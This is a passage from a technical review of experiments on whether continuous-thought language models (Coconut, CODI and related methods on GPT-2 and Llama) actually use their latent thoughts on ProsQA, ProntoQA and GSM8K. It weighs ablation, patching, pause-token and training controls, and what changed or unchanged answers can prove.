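For their causal tracing, Aswal and colleagues patched hidden states from the original problem into a run on a partner problem. The average divergences in their appendix give approximately these indirect effects, where 1 means full recovery:

| Model and task | Whole question restored | Best single thought restored | All thoughts restored |
|---|---|---|---|
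| Coconut, GPT-2, ProsQA | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Coconut, GPT-2, GSM8K | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.69 |
| CODI, GPT-2, GSM8K | 0.60 | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| Coconut, Llama, GSM8K | 0.49 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| CODI, Llama, GSM8K | 0.55 | 0.21 | 0.29 |

For Coconut on GPT-2, restoring the thoughts on GSM8K worked better than restoring the question. Although the input was still a different problem, the model's output moved more than two thirds of the way back to the original answer. The thoughts must therefore carry a good deal of information about the particular problem. The test can't show whether they carry intermediate results or a finished answer, because either would restore the output. Aswal and colleagues write that restoring the thoughts also gave the best recovery for CODI on GPT-2, but in their averages, recovery was higher when the question was restored.

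On ProsQA, the thoughts recovered almost nothing. The value of 0.07 corresponds to the original answer's probability rising from roughly 2 in ten million to 7 in ten million. Aswal and colleagues also patched the outputs of the attention and feed-forward parts of each layer separately. This had a small but measurable effect on ProsQA, which they take as further evidence that influence is a matter of degree.

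The test may also be too demanding for this task. A partner problem has its own categories, so the thoughts might have to supply a name that isn't in the partner question to restore "lempus" as the answer. A thought that only marked which of the two options was correct would then fail the test.

On Llama, the thoughts recovered much less on GSM8K, even though removing them had lowered both models' scores by 21 points. They are necessary on that benchmark but far from sufficient to carry the answer into another run.

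### Finding the sensitive directions

Two thoughts can differ in many respects that don't affect the answer. Aswal and colleagues therefore looked for the directions in which a small change affects the model's error most:

1. For each problem, they computed the gradient of the loss with respect to a thought. The gradient is a vector that points in the direction in which the error grows fastest.
2. They collected the gradients for all problems at that step and found the few directions that account for 95% of their total strength. These directions span a subspace, a kind of slice through the full space of possible thoughts.
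3. They split each thought $h$ into the part inside this subspace, $h^B$, and the remainder, $h^{\perp}$.
4. They multiplied the part inside by a factor $\alpha$ and put the two parts back together:

$$h \leftarrow h^{\perp} + \alpha\, h^{B}$$

Setting $\alpha = 0$ removes the sensitive part, $\alpha = 1$ leaves the thought as it was, and larger values amplify the part, up to a hundredfold. As a control, the researchers did the same with a random subspace of equal size. Removing the sensitive part gave these accuracies on GSM8K, in percent, with the results for removing all thoughts repeated for comparison:

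| Model | Average size of subspace | Intact | Sensitive part removed | Random part removed | All thoughts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut, GPT-2 | 127 of 768 dimensions | 35.7 | 9.2 | 34.6 | 7.7 |
| CODI, GPT-2 | 36 of 768 | 41.8 | 35.7 | 41.6 | 25.6 |
| Coconut, Llama | 303 of 2,048 | 33.2 | 31.3 | 33.4 | 12.1 |
| CODI, Llama | 168 of 2,048 | 44.4 | 11.3 | 44.6 | 23.5 |

For Coconut on GPT-2, removing a particular sixth of the dimensions did nearly as much damage as removing the thoughts altogether, while removing a random sixth did almost none. This is good evidence that the influence lies in a specific part of the vector.

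The result doesn't hold for Coconut on Llama, which loses 21 points without its thoughts but only about 2 without the sensitive part, so most of the influence must lie outside that part. A gradient describes the effect of a very small change, which may not predict the effect of removing a large part of the vector.

CODI on Llama has the opposite problem, because it did worse with incomplete thoughts than with no thoughts at all. It probably got wrong information from the damaged vectors, so part of its drop in accuracy would then reflect the damage rather than missing content. Aswal and colleagues write that the arithmetic results on Llama don't noticeably differ from those on GPT-2, but the accuracies in the table clearly do.

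On ProsQA, removing the sensitive part changed accuracy by at most 0.6 points in any of these models. Amplifying it had very different effects on Coconut and CODI. The table gives the share of answers that changed, with the random control in brackets:

| Model on ProsQA | Amplified 5 times | 10 times | 50 times | 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut, GPT-2 | 0% (0%) | 0.2% (0%) | 17.2% (0.3%) | 34.4% (1.2%) |
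| CODI, GPT-2 | 0.6% (0.5%) | 1.2% (0.7%) | 0.8% (1.0%) | 1.2% (0.9%) |
| Coconut, Llama | 50.0% (0%) | 62.6% (0%) | 77.4% (0.2%) | 79.0% (0.3%) |
| CODI, Llama | 0% (0%) | 0% (0%) | 0% (0%) | 0% (0%) |

The Llama model trained with Coconut is the most striking case. Its sensitive subspace has two dimensions and contains about 2% of the length of a thought, so amplifying that component fivefold shifts the vector by less than a tenth of its length. This shift changed half of the answers, although removing all six thoughts had not reduced the model's accuracy.

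These results are hard to reconcile with the view that continuous thoughts are strict placeholders, whose content makes no difference to the answer. But an edit can give a thought an influence it doesn't normally have, as the edits by Chang and colleagues did. The original thoughts may contribute nothing on ProsQA even if the model is sensitive to unusual values at those positions. Flip rates also don't show whether the model switched to the other category or produced nonsense.

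By contrast, CODI's thoughts on ProsQA behaved like placeholders even when Aswal and colleagues amplified the sensitive part a hundredfold. The researchers argue that, in general, models use thoughts to varying degrees, but on ProsQA their amplification experiment supports this only for Coconut.

On GSM8K, only small amplifications are informative. Doubling the sensitive part changed more answers than doubling a random part in all four models, for example 24.6% against 10.7% for CODI on GPT-2. Amplifications of tenfold or more mostly measure how easily the model breaks, because at that size random directions changed about as many answers as the sensitive ones, or more. For CODI on GPT-2, amplifying the sensitive directions a hundredfold changed 40% of answers, while amplifying random ones by the same factor changed 94%.

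The choice of loss doesn't seem to explain the results. Aswal and colleagues first computed the gradients from the loss on the correct answer, then repeated the procedure with the model's own predicted answer and got much the same pattern.

### How influential thoughts change between steps

If a model reasons through its thoughts, the thoughts should change as the reasoning proceeds. Aswal and colleagues tested this by predicting each thought from the ones before it. One method copied the previous thought, and another used a small neural network trained to make the prediction. They scored the predictions with $R^2$, which is 1 for a perfect prediction, 0 for one no better than always guessing the average thought, and negative for anything worse.

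They also measured how much the sensitive directions at one step overlap with those at the next:

$$s_t = \text{mean}\left(\sigma(B_t^{\top} B_{t+1})^2\right)$$

Here the columns of $B_t$ are the sensitive directions at step $t$, and $\sigma$ gives the cosines of the angles between the two subspaces. A value of 1 means the same directions matter at both steps, and 0 means the two sets are perpendicular.

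| Model and task | $R^2$, copying | $R^2$, small network | Overlap of sensitive directions | Points lost without thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut, GPT-2, ProsQA | 0.99 | 0.48 | 0.97 | 0.2 |
| CODI, GPT-2, ProsQA | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Coconut, GPT-2, GSM8K | −0.66 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 28.0 |
| CODI, GPT-2, GSM8K | −0.68 | 0.48 | 0.27 | 16.2 |
| Coconut, Llama, ProsQA | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0 |
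| CODI, Llama, ProsQA | −2.09 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 0 |
| Coconut, Llama, GSM8K | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.93 | 21.1 |
| CODI, Llama, GSM8K | −0.49 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 21.1 |

On ProsQA, where GPT-2 doesn't need the thoughts, both the thoughts and their sensitive directions hardly change from step to step. On GSM8K, where it does need them, the thoughts change a lot, in a way that the small network can partly predict.

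The pattern fails in both directions on Llama. Coconut's thoughts on GSM8K barely change between steps, yet removing them lowers accuracy by 21 points. CODI's thoughts on ProsQA change a great deal, but the model performs as well without them. Aswal and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that geometry doesn't track influence on Llama, though they still present the link as general in their abstract. So the amount a thought changes between steps is not a reliable sign of whether it matters.

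In the GPT-2 results on GSM8K, the number of sensitive directions alternates between high and low from step to step, at 51, 14, 64, 18, 57 and 13. This fits earlier work on CODI. *Scratchpad Thinking* had proposed that steps alternate between storing numbers and computing with them, and a step that stores numbers might well have more directions that affect the answer.

A second way of dividing the vectors reveals more about their content. Aswal and colleagues split each thought into a part shared by all thoughts at that step, a part shared by all thoughts on that problem, and a remainder. For the second thought in Carmen's problem, the first part would be what second thoughts have in common across problems, and the second would be what all six thoughts on her problem have in common. If the second thought holds the 30 minutes for the crosswords, that number should be mainly in the remainder.

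For Coconut and CODI on GPT-2, removing the remainder lowered GSM8K accuracy the most, while keeping only the remainder lowered it little. Removing what thoughts at the same step share lowered it the least. The information that matters in these models is evidently specific to both the problem and the step, as expected of an intermediate result. On Llama, removing any of the three parts lowered accuracy somewhat.

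### Whether degrees of influence are a rival explanation

The third view can describe the cases that fit the other two, and it conflicts with them only when someone extends them to continuous thoughts in general. In CODI on ProsQA, the influence of the thoughts is at or very near zero, so the placeholder view is right there. Coconut on GSM8K with GPT-2 is near the other end of the scale. Aswal and colleagues describe earlier work, including that of Cui and colleagues, as treating thoughts as either used or bypassed. That seems a little unfair to Cui and colleagues, whose results under noise varied with the task, the model and the training.

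The claim that influence varies is also hard to refute, since almost any set of results would fit it. It would be more informative if different tests agreed on how much influence a given model's thoughts have. On GPT-2, the tests agree at least on which model depends more on its thoughts for GSM8K. Coconut loses more accuracy than CODI without its thoughts (28 points against 16), recovers more when the experimenter restores them (0.69 against 0.48), and loses more without the sensitive part (27 points against 6).

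On Llama, CODI and Coconut both lose 21 points without their thoughts. When the thoughts are restored, CODI recovers somewhat more than Coconut, 0.29 against 0.20. Without the sensitive part, CODI loses 33 points and Coconut loses 2. A single degree of influence can't summarise these results, because each figure measures the effect of one intervention, and a model can rank high on one and low on another.

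An intermediate average also doesn't show how much each answer depends on the thoughts. CODI on GPT-2 keeps about three fifths of its GSM8K accuracy without thoughts. Every answer might depend on them a little, or some might depend on them completely and the rest not at all. A flip rate of 0.2 is ambiguous in the same way. Shifts in probability on single problems would help to distinguish these cases, but Li et al. and Aswal et al. mainly report averages.

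The views differ most over whether thoughts hold needed results, and the size of a thought's influence doesn't settle this. If Carmen's second thought holds the 30 but the model can also work out the 30 from the question, changing the thought may have only a weak effect, even though it holds a real intermediate result. A vector of zeros can have a large effect without containing anything. Aswal and colleagues call influence on behaviour a necessary but not sufficient sign of a mechanism. Neither group tested content directly by swapping in a different value and checking whether the answer changed as predicted.

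## Whether the gains come from the thoughts or from the training

A Coconut model could outscore a plain model even if its continuous thoughts did nothing. The plain model trains only on questions and answers, while the Coconut model also trains on worked solutions, and its ordinary layers may learn from them. If so, it should keep its advantage when an experimenter removes the thoughts.

Comparing accuracy alone can't show whether the gains come from the thoughts or from the training, because the models differ in several ways at once. When Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained GPT-2 on ProsQA, Coconut was trained for 50 passes through the data, while the models that answered directly or wrote out their reasoning were trained for 25. Coconut scored 98.0%, compared with 76.0% for direct answers and 74.2% for written reasoning. On Llama 3.2 1B, where all three were trained for ten passes, Coconut's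 lead was smaller. It scored 97.6%, compared with 87.8% for direct answers and 95.2% for written reasoning.

In an earlier workshop version of the paper, Dilgren and Wiegreffe left open two explanations of why some models don't need their thoughts. The tasks might be too easy to require them, or the training might produce the gains by itself. The later version adds an experiment to distinguish between these explanations.

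### Stopping the thoughts early

Dilgren and Wiegreffe first measured how much of its reasoning a model needs before its answer stops changing. They stopped Coconut and CODI after anywhere from zero to five of the six thoughts and, for comparison, removed whole steps from written reasoning. The table gives the average share of the reasoning needed for a stable match, in percent:

| Base model and task | Written reasoning | Coconut | CODI |
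|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, GSM8K-Aug | 99.3 | 69.0 | 53.6 |
| GPT-2, ProntoQA | 47.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| GPT-2, ProsQA | 97.7 | 0.0 | 4.0 |
| Llama, GSM8K-Aug | 90.6 | 22.5 | 37.7 |
| Llama, ProntoQA | 54.7 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| Llama, ProsQA | 74.7 | 0.0 | 0.7 |

On the two logic tasks, the models almost always gave their final answer even with no thoughts. The probability of that answer was close to 1 however many thoughts the model had. Replacing every thought with its step average changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points.

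ProntoQA may also be easier than it looks. Dilgren and Wiegreffe noticed that choosing the category with the most onward links at each step always leads to the property in the question. In one problem, Max is both a vumpus and a lorpus. The text links vumpuses to two further categories and lorpuses to only one, so the rule selects the vumpus branch. A model could approximate this rule by counting how often each word appears. A high score on ProntoQA therefore doesn't require logic, although nobody has shown that the models use this shortcut.

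The results differ on GSM8K-Aug, where Coconut needed an average of about four of its six thoughts on GPT-2 and between one and two on Llama. The number needed varied widely between problems, with standard deviations of about two thoughts. Replacing the thoughts with averages lowered CODI's score by 31.5 points on GPT-2 and 25.0 on Llama. It lowered Coconut's score by 26.0 points on GPT-2 but only 5.8 on Llama.

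With average thoughts, CODI on GPT-2 had about 11% accuracy, while the CODI model of Aswal and colleagues still had 25.6% with no thoughts. These are separately trained models, but the gap suggests that CODI uses the averages as content and makes errors because of them. Coconut on Llama looks like the opposite case. With average thoughts it scored 29.9%, about the same as the 30.1% of a model trained only to answer directly, and it hadn't been far ahead of that model to begin with.

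### One model that answers in three ways

Early stopping shows that a trained model can do without its thoughts on the logic tasks. It doesn't show where the model's accuracy comes from. To find out, Dilgren and Wiegreffe followed the method of Cywiński and colleagues and trained single models to answer directly, after written reasoning or after continuous thoughts. For Coconut, the loss was

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{thoughts}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{written}} + \gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{direct}}$$

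with all three weights set to 1. CODI's loss had the same three terms and its usual distillation term.

Markers after the question select the mode. In direct mode, the end-of-thought marker follows the question immediately, so the input is nearly the same as in early stopping with no thoughts. The difference is that the model has now practised answering from it. Since the modes share weights and training data, any gap between them must arise at test time. The accuracies on the logic tasks were, in percent:

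| Model | ProntoQA, direct | ProntoQA, thoughts | ProsQA, direct | ProsQA, thoughts | ProsQA, written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut, GPT-2 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 94.2 | 94.2 | 88.2 |
| CODI, GPT-2 | 94.5 | 94.8 | 79.8 | 80.0 | 72.6 |
| Coconut, Llama | 94.9 | 94.9 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 98.4 |
| CODI, Llama | 93.4 | 93.4 | 96.8 | 96.4 | 94.8 |

Continuous thoughts changed accuracy by at most 0.4 points. When answering directly on ProsQA, a GPT-2 model trained only on answers scored 76.0%, while one also trained with Coconut scored 94.2%. The training therefore accounts for at least 18 of the 22 points by which the ordinary Coconut model beat the answer-only model.

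Direct answering also beat written reasoning on ProsQA in all four models. Hao and colleagues attributed Coconut's lead over written reasoning to what continuous thoughts can represent, but direct answering shows the same lead without using any. Written steps may instead hurt performance on this task, since a model that writes down a wrong step then has to continue from it.

This is strong evidence that the gains on the logic tasks come from training, but it doesn't show which part of the training is responsible. The direct mode learned alongside the other two, so it could have benefited from the worked solutions, from Coconut's gradual removal of steps, or from the additional passes through the data.

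### The contradiction in arithmetic

On GSM8K, comparing the same models with direct answering seems to contradict the early-stopping results. Dilgren and Wiegreffe subtract the accuracy of continuous thoughts from that of direct answering, so a positive difference means that continuous thoughts did worse. The differences were 0.3 for Coconut on GPT-2, −0.9 for Coconut on Llama, −5.9 for CODI on GPT-2 and 2.4 for CODI on Llama. Only CODI on GPT-2 gained much from its thoughts, although early stopping had shown that all four ordinary models needed some of theirs.

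The absolute accuracies explain most of the conflict. This table sets the three-mode models beside models trained for a single way of answering:

| GSM8K accuracy, % | Direct, single-mode | Thoughts, single-mode | Direct, three-mode | Thoughts, three-mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut, GPT-2 | 16.8 | 33.1 | 22.4 | 22.1 |
| CODI, GPT-2 | 16.8 | 42.2 | 27.8 | 33.7 |
| Coconut, Llama | 30.1 | 35.7 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
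| CODI, Llama | 30.1 | 56.0 | 36.1 | 33.7 |

Direct answering improved by 6 to 11 points in three of the four models, so training on worked solutions does help with arithmetic. But the gap also shrank because accuracy with thoughts fell in every model, by 22 points for CODI on Llama. The small differences that remain are therefore between direct answering and a weakened form of continuous thought, and they can't show that a normally trained CODI model gets nothing from its thoughts.

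Scores for written reasoning fell much less. The three-mode Coconut models scored 41.3% on GPT-2 and 59.4% on Llama when using written reasoning, almost the same as single-mode models. Learning to answer directly seems to interfere specifically with learning to use thoughts. If the model can lower its error by answering directly, training may do less to make it store useful information in the thoughts. The choice of checkpoint may also have contributed. The researchers kept the one with the best harmonic mean across the three modes, which may not be the best one for thoughts.

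The earlier three-mode CODI model of Cywiński and colleagues supports this reading. It solved 36.7% of GSM8K problems when answering directly, close to the 36.1% here, but 41.6% with continuous thoughts, against 33.7% here. Since both models are attempts at the same method, how well the thoughts work is evidently sensitive to details of training, and a near tie in one run is weak evidence about the method in general.

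Early stopping tests whether a model that learned to use thoughts can work without them, while a three-mode model tests whether the same network could have learned to work without them. Combining the two experiments gives a rough division of the gains. For CODI on GPT-2, richer training raises direct-answer accuracy from 16.8% to 27.8%, and the full model reaches 42.2%. So about 11 of the 25 points don't require thoughts at test time, and the direct mode never achieved the other 14. On Llama, the same calculation attributes 6 points to the training and 20 to the thoughts.

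Continuous thoughts seem to account for a smaller share of Coconut's gains. The stepwise deletion method, which has no continuous thoughts, reached 30.0% in Hao and colleagues' original comparison, only four percentage points below Coconut.

### Pause tokens under the same curriculum

At test time, a continuous thought gives the model an extra position at which to compute and the result of the previous step as input. Comparisons within the three-mode models can't separate the effects of these, because direct answering lacks both. Aswal and colleagues trained a control with the extra positions but not the recurrence. It follows Coconut's format and curriculum but takes a learned pause token as input at each thought position.

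A pause position can still hold a result that the model can use when it produces the answer. In Carmen's puzzle problem, it could store the 30 minutes spent on crosswords, if the model can work out 30 in a single pass through its layers.

The accuracies, in percent, were:

| Model | ProsQA | ProsQA, positions removed | GSM8K | GSM8K, positions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause tokens, GPT-2 | 95.4 | 95.6 | 26.4 | 21.4 |
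| Coconut, GPT-2 | 98.0 | 97.8 | 35.7 | 7.7 |
| Pause tokens, Llama | 99.8 | 99.8 | 26.8 | 3.9 |
| Coconut, Llama | 99.6 | 99.6 | 33.2 | 12.1 |

On ProsQA with GPT-2, Coconut's advantage is 13 questions out of 500. The 95% confidence intervals overlap slightly, and on Llama the pause model matches Coconut. Recurrence therefore adds little or nothing on this task.

On GSM8K, Coconut leads by 9.3 points on GPT-2, close to the ten points in Hao and colleagues' original test, and by 6.4 points on Llama. The GPT-2 intervals, 24.1–28.7% and 33.4–38.1%, don't overlap. They cover only the uncertainty from the choice of test problems, so another training run could still give a different gap. But two independent groups have found almost the same difference on GPT-2, so it is unlikely to be an accident of training. This is the best available evidence that feeding the hidden state back improves arithmetic.

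A large drop after removing the thoughts can't show that a model reasons by recurrence. On Llama, removing the pause tokens lowered the score by 22.8 points, slightly more than removing Coconut's thoughts did, even though pause tokens carry nothing forward from one step to the next. The model may have used the positions for storage, or it may never have learned to answer GSM8K questions without them.

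In another control, Aswal and colleagues kept the recurrence but changed the curriculum so that 30% of training updates came from a stage other than the current one. GSM8K accuracy on Llama was 51.7%, more than 18 points above ordinary Coconut, but on GPT-2 it was 30.8%, about five points below. Changing the training schedule alone can therefore affect accuracy more than the presence of recurrence does.

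Without its thoughts, the disturbed model scored 39.1% on GPT-2 and 49.4% on Llama. It may have done this by writing out its reasoning rather than answering directly, because mixing the stages keeps examples with written steps in the training until the end. Its scores are not far below the 41.9% and 53.3% reached by models trained to write out their reasoning.

### Search and scratchpad patterns without recurrence

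Supporters of continuous reasoning have also pointed to patterns inside the thoughts. If recurrence produces a pattern, a model without recurrence should not show it. Aswal and colleagues checked this for two well-known patterns.

In ProsQA, Hao and colleagues had interrupted the model after some of its thoughts and measured the probability it gave to each category it might name next. Probability was spread over several candidates at first and later concentrated on those leading to the target, which they took as a sign of search. Aswal and colleagues repeated the measurement over the whole test set, looking one link further into the graph with each thought. The table shows how often the most probable candidate was a correct one on GPT-2, in percent:

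| Thoughts or pauses so far | Coconut | Pause tokens | Coconut, disturbed curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.1 | 64.9 | 90.7 |
| 2 | 63.2 | 71.6 | 89.1 |
| 3 | 85.2 | 88.6 | 86.6 |
| 4 | 92.9 | 97.3 | 70.9 |

The pause model reproduces Coconut's rise and ends slightly higher. The spread of probability also narrows about equally in both models. The disturbed model, which does have recurrence, shows the reverse trend. So on GPT-2, the pattern depends on the curriculum. Part of the rise may also come from the changing set of problems, since only 182 of the 500 could be tested at the fourth step.

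The scratchpad pattern comes from arithmetic. Shen and colleagues had decoded CODI's thoughts and found intermediate results in them. Aswal and colleagues counted how often the tokens decoded at a thought position included an intermediate result from the worked solution. They did the same with untrained models and with models trained only on written reasoning, forcing both to run through thought positions they had never learned to use:

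| Model | Hit rate, GPT-2 | Accuracy, GPT-2 | Hit rate, Llama | Accuracy, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No task training | 0.4% | 1.4% | 30.7% | 7.7% |
| Written reasoning | 28.2% | 41.9% | 27.4% | 53.3% |
| Pause tokens | 62.1% | 26.4% | 58.2% | 26.8% |
| Coconut | 45.4% | 35.7% | 72.5% | 33.2% |
| Coconut, disturbed curriculum | 42.1% | 30.8% | 9.0% | 51.7% |
| CODI | 41.5% | 41.8% | 30.2% | 44.6% |

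Readable numbers don't require recurrence. On GPT-2, the pause model has the highest hit rate but much lower accuracy than CODI. On Llama, a model not trained on the task matches CODI's hit rate. The disturbed Coconut model has the lowest hit rate there but the second-highest accuracy, after written reasoning.

The model trained on written reasoning also shows the alternation seen in CODI's thoughts. On GPT-2, CODI's hit rate switches between more than 70% and less than 1% from one position to the next. The other model's hit rate alternates less sharply, at 52%, 7%, 41%, 10%, 39%, 12% and 36%. CODI on Llama has no such regular alternation.

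Decoding is more informative within a single model. Dilgren and Wiegreffe searched the thoughts for complete worked solutions, allowing each step to use numbers from the question as inputs. They found a solution for 93% of the problems that Coconut on GPT-2 got right, and for 65% to 71% of those that the other three models got right. For wrong answers, the share was 24% to 36%. Solutions taken at random from other problems appeared at most 8% of the time.

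Dilgren and Wiegreffe also changed numbers in the question and checked whether the decoded results changed to match. For Coconut on GPT-2, a complete decoded solution passed at least one of three such checks per step in 93% of correctly answered problems, and all three in 67%. So the decoded numbers follow from the question and accompany correct answers. But a number computed at a pause position could pass the same checks, and they don't claim that the answer depends on the solutions they decode.

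These controls weaken the argument that readable numbers in the thoughts are evidence of recurrent reasoning. They don't undermine the replacement experiments on CODI, in which inserting a different number led the model towards a different answer. A model can depend on a result stored at a thought position whether it computed that result through recurrence or in one pass through its layers.

### Weak and strong supervision

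If training explains much of the gain, a different training objective should change how much a model relies on its thoughts. Cui and colleagues tested this by comparing two methods they class as weakly supervised, Coconut and CODI, with two they class as strongly supervised, SIM-CoT and CoLaR. They used the version of SIM-CoT built on CODI, and had each CoLaR thought stand for five consecutive tokens of written reasoning.

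Cui and colleagues first varied the number of thoughts at test time. On GSM8K, accuracy generally rose with more thoughts for every method. With no thoughts, CODI on Llama still solved about 30% of the problems. They call this shortcut behaviour, but a model can't guess the answers to 30% of open-ended arithmetic problems, so its ordinary layers must be doing real calculations. The figure is nearly the same as the 30.1% that Dilgren and Wiegreffe measured for a plain Llama model. CODI's training therefore seems to have little effect on how well the model answers directly, and the remaining 25 points or so of accuracy appear only when the model has its thoughts.

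On ProsQA, accuracy hardly changed with the number of thoughts for any method except CoLaR, which fell to about 50%, the level of guessing. On GSM8K without thoughts, CoLaR fell almost to zero. A plain model does far better, so CoLaR apparently never learned to answer arithmetic problems without thoughts.

Their noise test gave a similar ranking, but it has one weakness that varying the number of thoughts avoids. Cui and colleagues describe adding the noise to "the latent token" after the thoughts have finished. If they altered only the last thought, the model could still have read the earlier ones, and some of the remaining accuracy would then come from them rather than from a shortcut.

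SIM-CoT has strong supervision but behaves like the weakly supervised Coconut and CODI on ProsQA, so only CoLaR supports the claim that strong supervision prevents shortcuts on that task. CoLaR also differs from the other methods in more than the strength of its supervision. For example, it varies the number of thoughts from problem to problem by default, and the researchers had to override this for the test. Still, the difference between CoLaR and SIM-CoT makes sense, because SIM-CoT's training doesn't force the model to use the steps that its thoughts encode.

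Cui and colleagues conclude from their separate test of search that stronger supervision also leaves the thoughts less able to keep several possibilities open. It can lower accuracy too. On GPT-2, CoLaR scored 77.5% on ProsQA without noise, hardly better than a plain model and twenty points below Coconut. On Llama it scored 98.2%, so the loss isn't inevitable. But if most of the gain on ProsQA comes from what the ordinary layers learn, a method that makes the model depend on its thoughts may lose that gain.

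### Experiments that could separate the explanations

A cleaner test would train three models on the same worked solutions for the same number of passes. One would answer directly, one would use pause tokens before answering, and one would use continuous thoughts. If all three scored the same, the training would explain the gain. If pause tokens and continuous thoughts did equally well and both beat direct answering, the benefit would come from extra computation. The results would support recurrence only if continuous thoughts beat both alternatives.

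The existing results come close to this design, but their training schedules aren't matched closely enough. In Hao and colleagues' original comparison, two ways of removing the written steps without adding thoughts scored 21.6% and 30.0% on GSM8K, a difference nearly as large as the apparent effect of recurrence. Each of the three models would therefore need its own best schedule, and several training runs to show how much the scores vary by chance.

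A better three-mode model would also help. It would have to be as accurate with thoughts as a model trained only to use thoughts, which for CODI on Llama means 56% rather than 34%. Researchers could then compare the modes problem by problem and check whether the problems solved only with thoughts are the ones with the most steps.

The number of steps matters because a model that answers directly must do them all in a fixed stack of layers, while each continuous thought adds another pass through the stack. Training can teach the direct model to use its layers well, but that advantage should run out as the chain of dependent steps gets longer. Liang and Pan's arithmetic with a prime modulus would make a good test because the model can't discard any earlier input. CODI beat direct answering in their comparison, but the direct model had no worked solutions to learn from. If a direct model that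 had learned from worked solutions kept up with CODI on short problems but fell further behind with every added step, training alone could hardly explain the difference.

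## What a changed or unchanged answer can prove

An unchanged answer after an intervention doesn't by itself prove that the model wasn't using the thought, nor does a changed answer prove that the thought held reasoning. Each conclusion needs a further premise that is often false.

### If the answer survives

Written out in full, the argument from an unchanged answer is:

1. If the model uses a thought to reach its answer, changing the thought will change the answer.
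2. The experimenter has changed the thought.
3. The answer is the same as before.
4. So the model doesn't use the thought.

A model may use a thought even if removing it doesn't change the answer. For example, if an experimenter blanks out the 30 in Carmen's second thought, the model may work out the number again from the question.

For the same reason, a fall in accuracy can understate how much the thoughts contain. Suppose that in a set of 100 problems, the model could solve 60 from the thoughts alone and 70 from the question alone, with 50 problems in both groups. With both sources, it solves 60 + 70 − 50 = 80. Without the thoughts, it still solves 70, so accuracy falls by only 10 points, because the model can solve 50 of the 60 problems from the question alone.

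A spare copy can also be in another thought, as it apparently was in Liang and Pan's arithmetic model, or the layers themselves may compensate. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues studied how language models recall facts. They replaced one attention layer's output with its output on a different prompt, then measured how much every layer contributed to the score of the most likely next word. Another layer compensated for the disabled one, even in models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and might lead it to develop backups.

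GPT-2 Small, the base of many Coconut and CODI models, has backups too. After the text "Anna and Tom came in, and Tom gave the keys to", certain attention heads (the units of an attention layer) copy "Anna" to the output. According to *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026), when researchers disable these heads, a backup head takes over and other heads that normally work against the copying have less effect.

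*Every Ablation Is a Dose* argues that the opposing parts are always coupled, like a weight and a counterweight, so removing one exposes the coupling rather than triggering a repair. Which account is right matters little for the argument about thoughts, because in either case removing a part can have a smaller effect than the part had while it was working.

Aswal and colleagues cite self-repair as a reason to think a model may use a thought even if it can answer without it. This caution is reasonable, but they don't identify a backup circuit in Coconut or CODI, and the researchers who studied self-repair disabled layers and heads, not continuous thoughts. One way to look for backups is to remove the main route first and see which other parts then matter more. Cywiński and colleagues did something similar. They blurred the numbers in the question and found that the thoughts could still restore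 some correct answers.

We shouldn't attribute every unchanged answer to a hidden backup, because then no experiment could count against the claim that a model uses its thoughts. With CODI on ProsQA, removing the thoughts, restoring them in another run and amplifying their sensitive part all had little or no effect. The simplest explanation is that CODI doesn't use its thoughts on this task. A single unchanged answer proves only that the model didn't need the original thought under that intervention.

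### When an intervention misses its target

The answer may also stay the same because the experimenter changed something the model never reads. At each position, every layer stores two vectors, called a key and a value, which later positions read through attention. The answer position in CODI gets its information about the thoughts from these stored vectors. A thought's last hidden state affects the answer only because the model feeds it into the next step, where it produces new keys and values. The hidden state from the final step isn't used again, so overwriting it can't affect the answer. This may partly explain why random vectors did no harm at the last two positions in the tests by Cywiński and colleagues.

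An independent experimenter ran into this problem while steering the CODI model that Cywiński and colleagues had released. Steering means adding a chosen vector to a hidden state to shift the model's behaviour. The experimenter took the average difference between thoughts at two steps and added multiples of it to one of the first four thoughts. The model then had to run one more step to turn the altered state into new keys and values. Accuracy was generally lower than without steering, and at the later thoughts it was about the same as with random vectors.

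Adding the differences directly to the stored keys and values had more effect. Most of them did worse than random vectors, but six raised accuracy when added and four others raised it when subtracted. A meaningful direction could well help when added and hurt when subtracted, or the reverse, but with so many pairs of steps and several strengths tested, a few improvements could also be luck.

The same experimenter then steered along the directions in which the thoughts vary most. After the altered keys and values had gone through another step, the result again matched that of a random vector. The experimenter speculates that the extra step loses the information, but the model may instead not use these directions. Either way, a change in accuracy after steering is evidence about the thoughts' content only if it differs from the change a random vector causes.

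### If the answer breaks

The argument from a broken answer has a similar form:

1. If a thought holds no reasoning, changing it will leave the answer as it was.
2. The experimenter changed the thought, and the answer broke.
3. So the thought held reasoning.

Replacing a thought can make a model fail because the new input is unlike anything in its training, even if the original thought contained nothing useful. This test therefore can't assume that replacing an empty thought is harmless. Aswal and colleagues and *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* both list such off-distribution effects among their limitations.

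A vector of zeros, for example, is not simply a blank. GPT-2 adds a position vector $p$ to every input, then rescales the result before the first attention layer:

$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x - \bar{x}}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(x) + \varepsilon}} + \beta$$

Here $\bar{x}$ and $\mathrm{Var}(x)$ are the average and variance of the numbers in $x$, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant. If the thought is zero, only $p$ remains, and the rescaling brings it to the size of a normal input. The first layer therefore gets a full-strength position signal in place of a thought.

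Llama doesn't add a position vector to its input, and its version of the rescaling leaves zeros as zeros. The query at that position is then zero, so attention spreads evenly over everything before it. Zeroing a thought therefore does different things to GPT-2 and Llama. In CODI, the effect also depends on whether the zeros go in before or after the small network that processes each thought. This weakens one of Li and colleagues' reasons for using zeros, that they make comparisons between models fairer.

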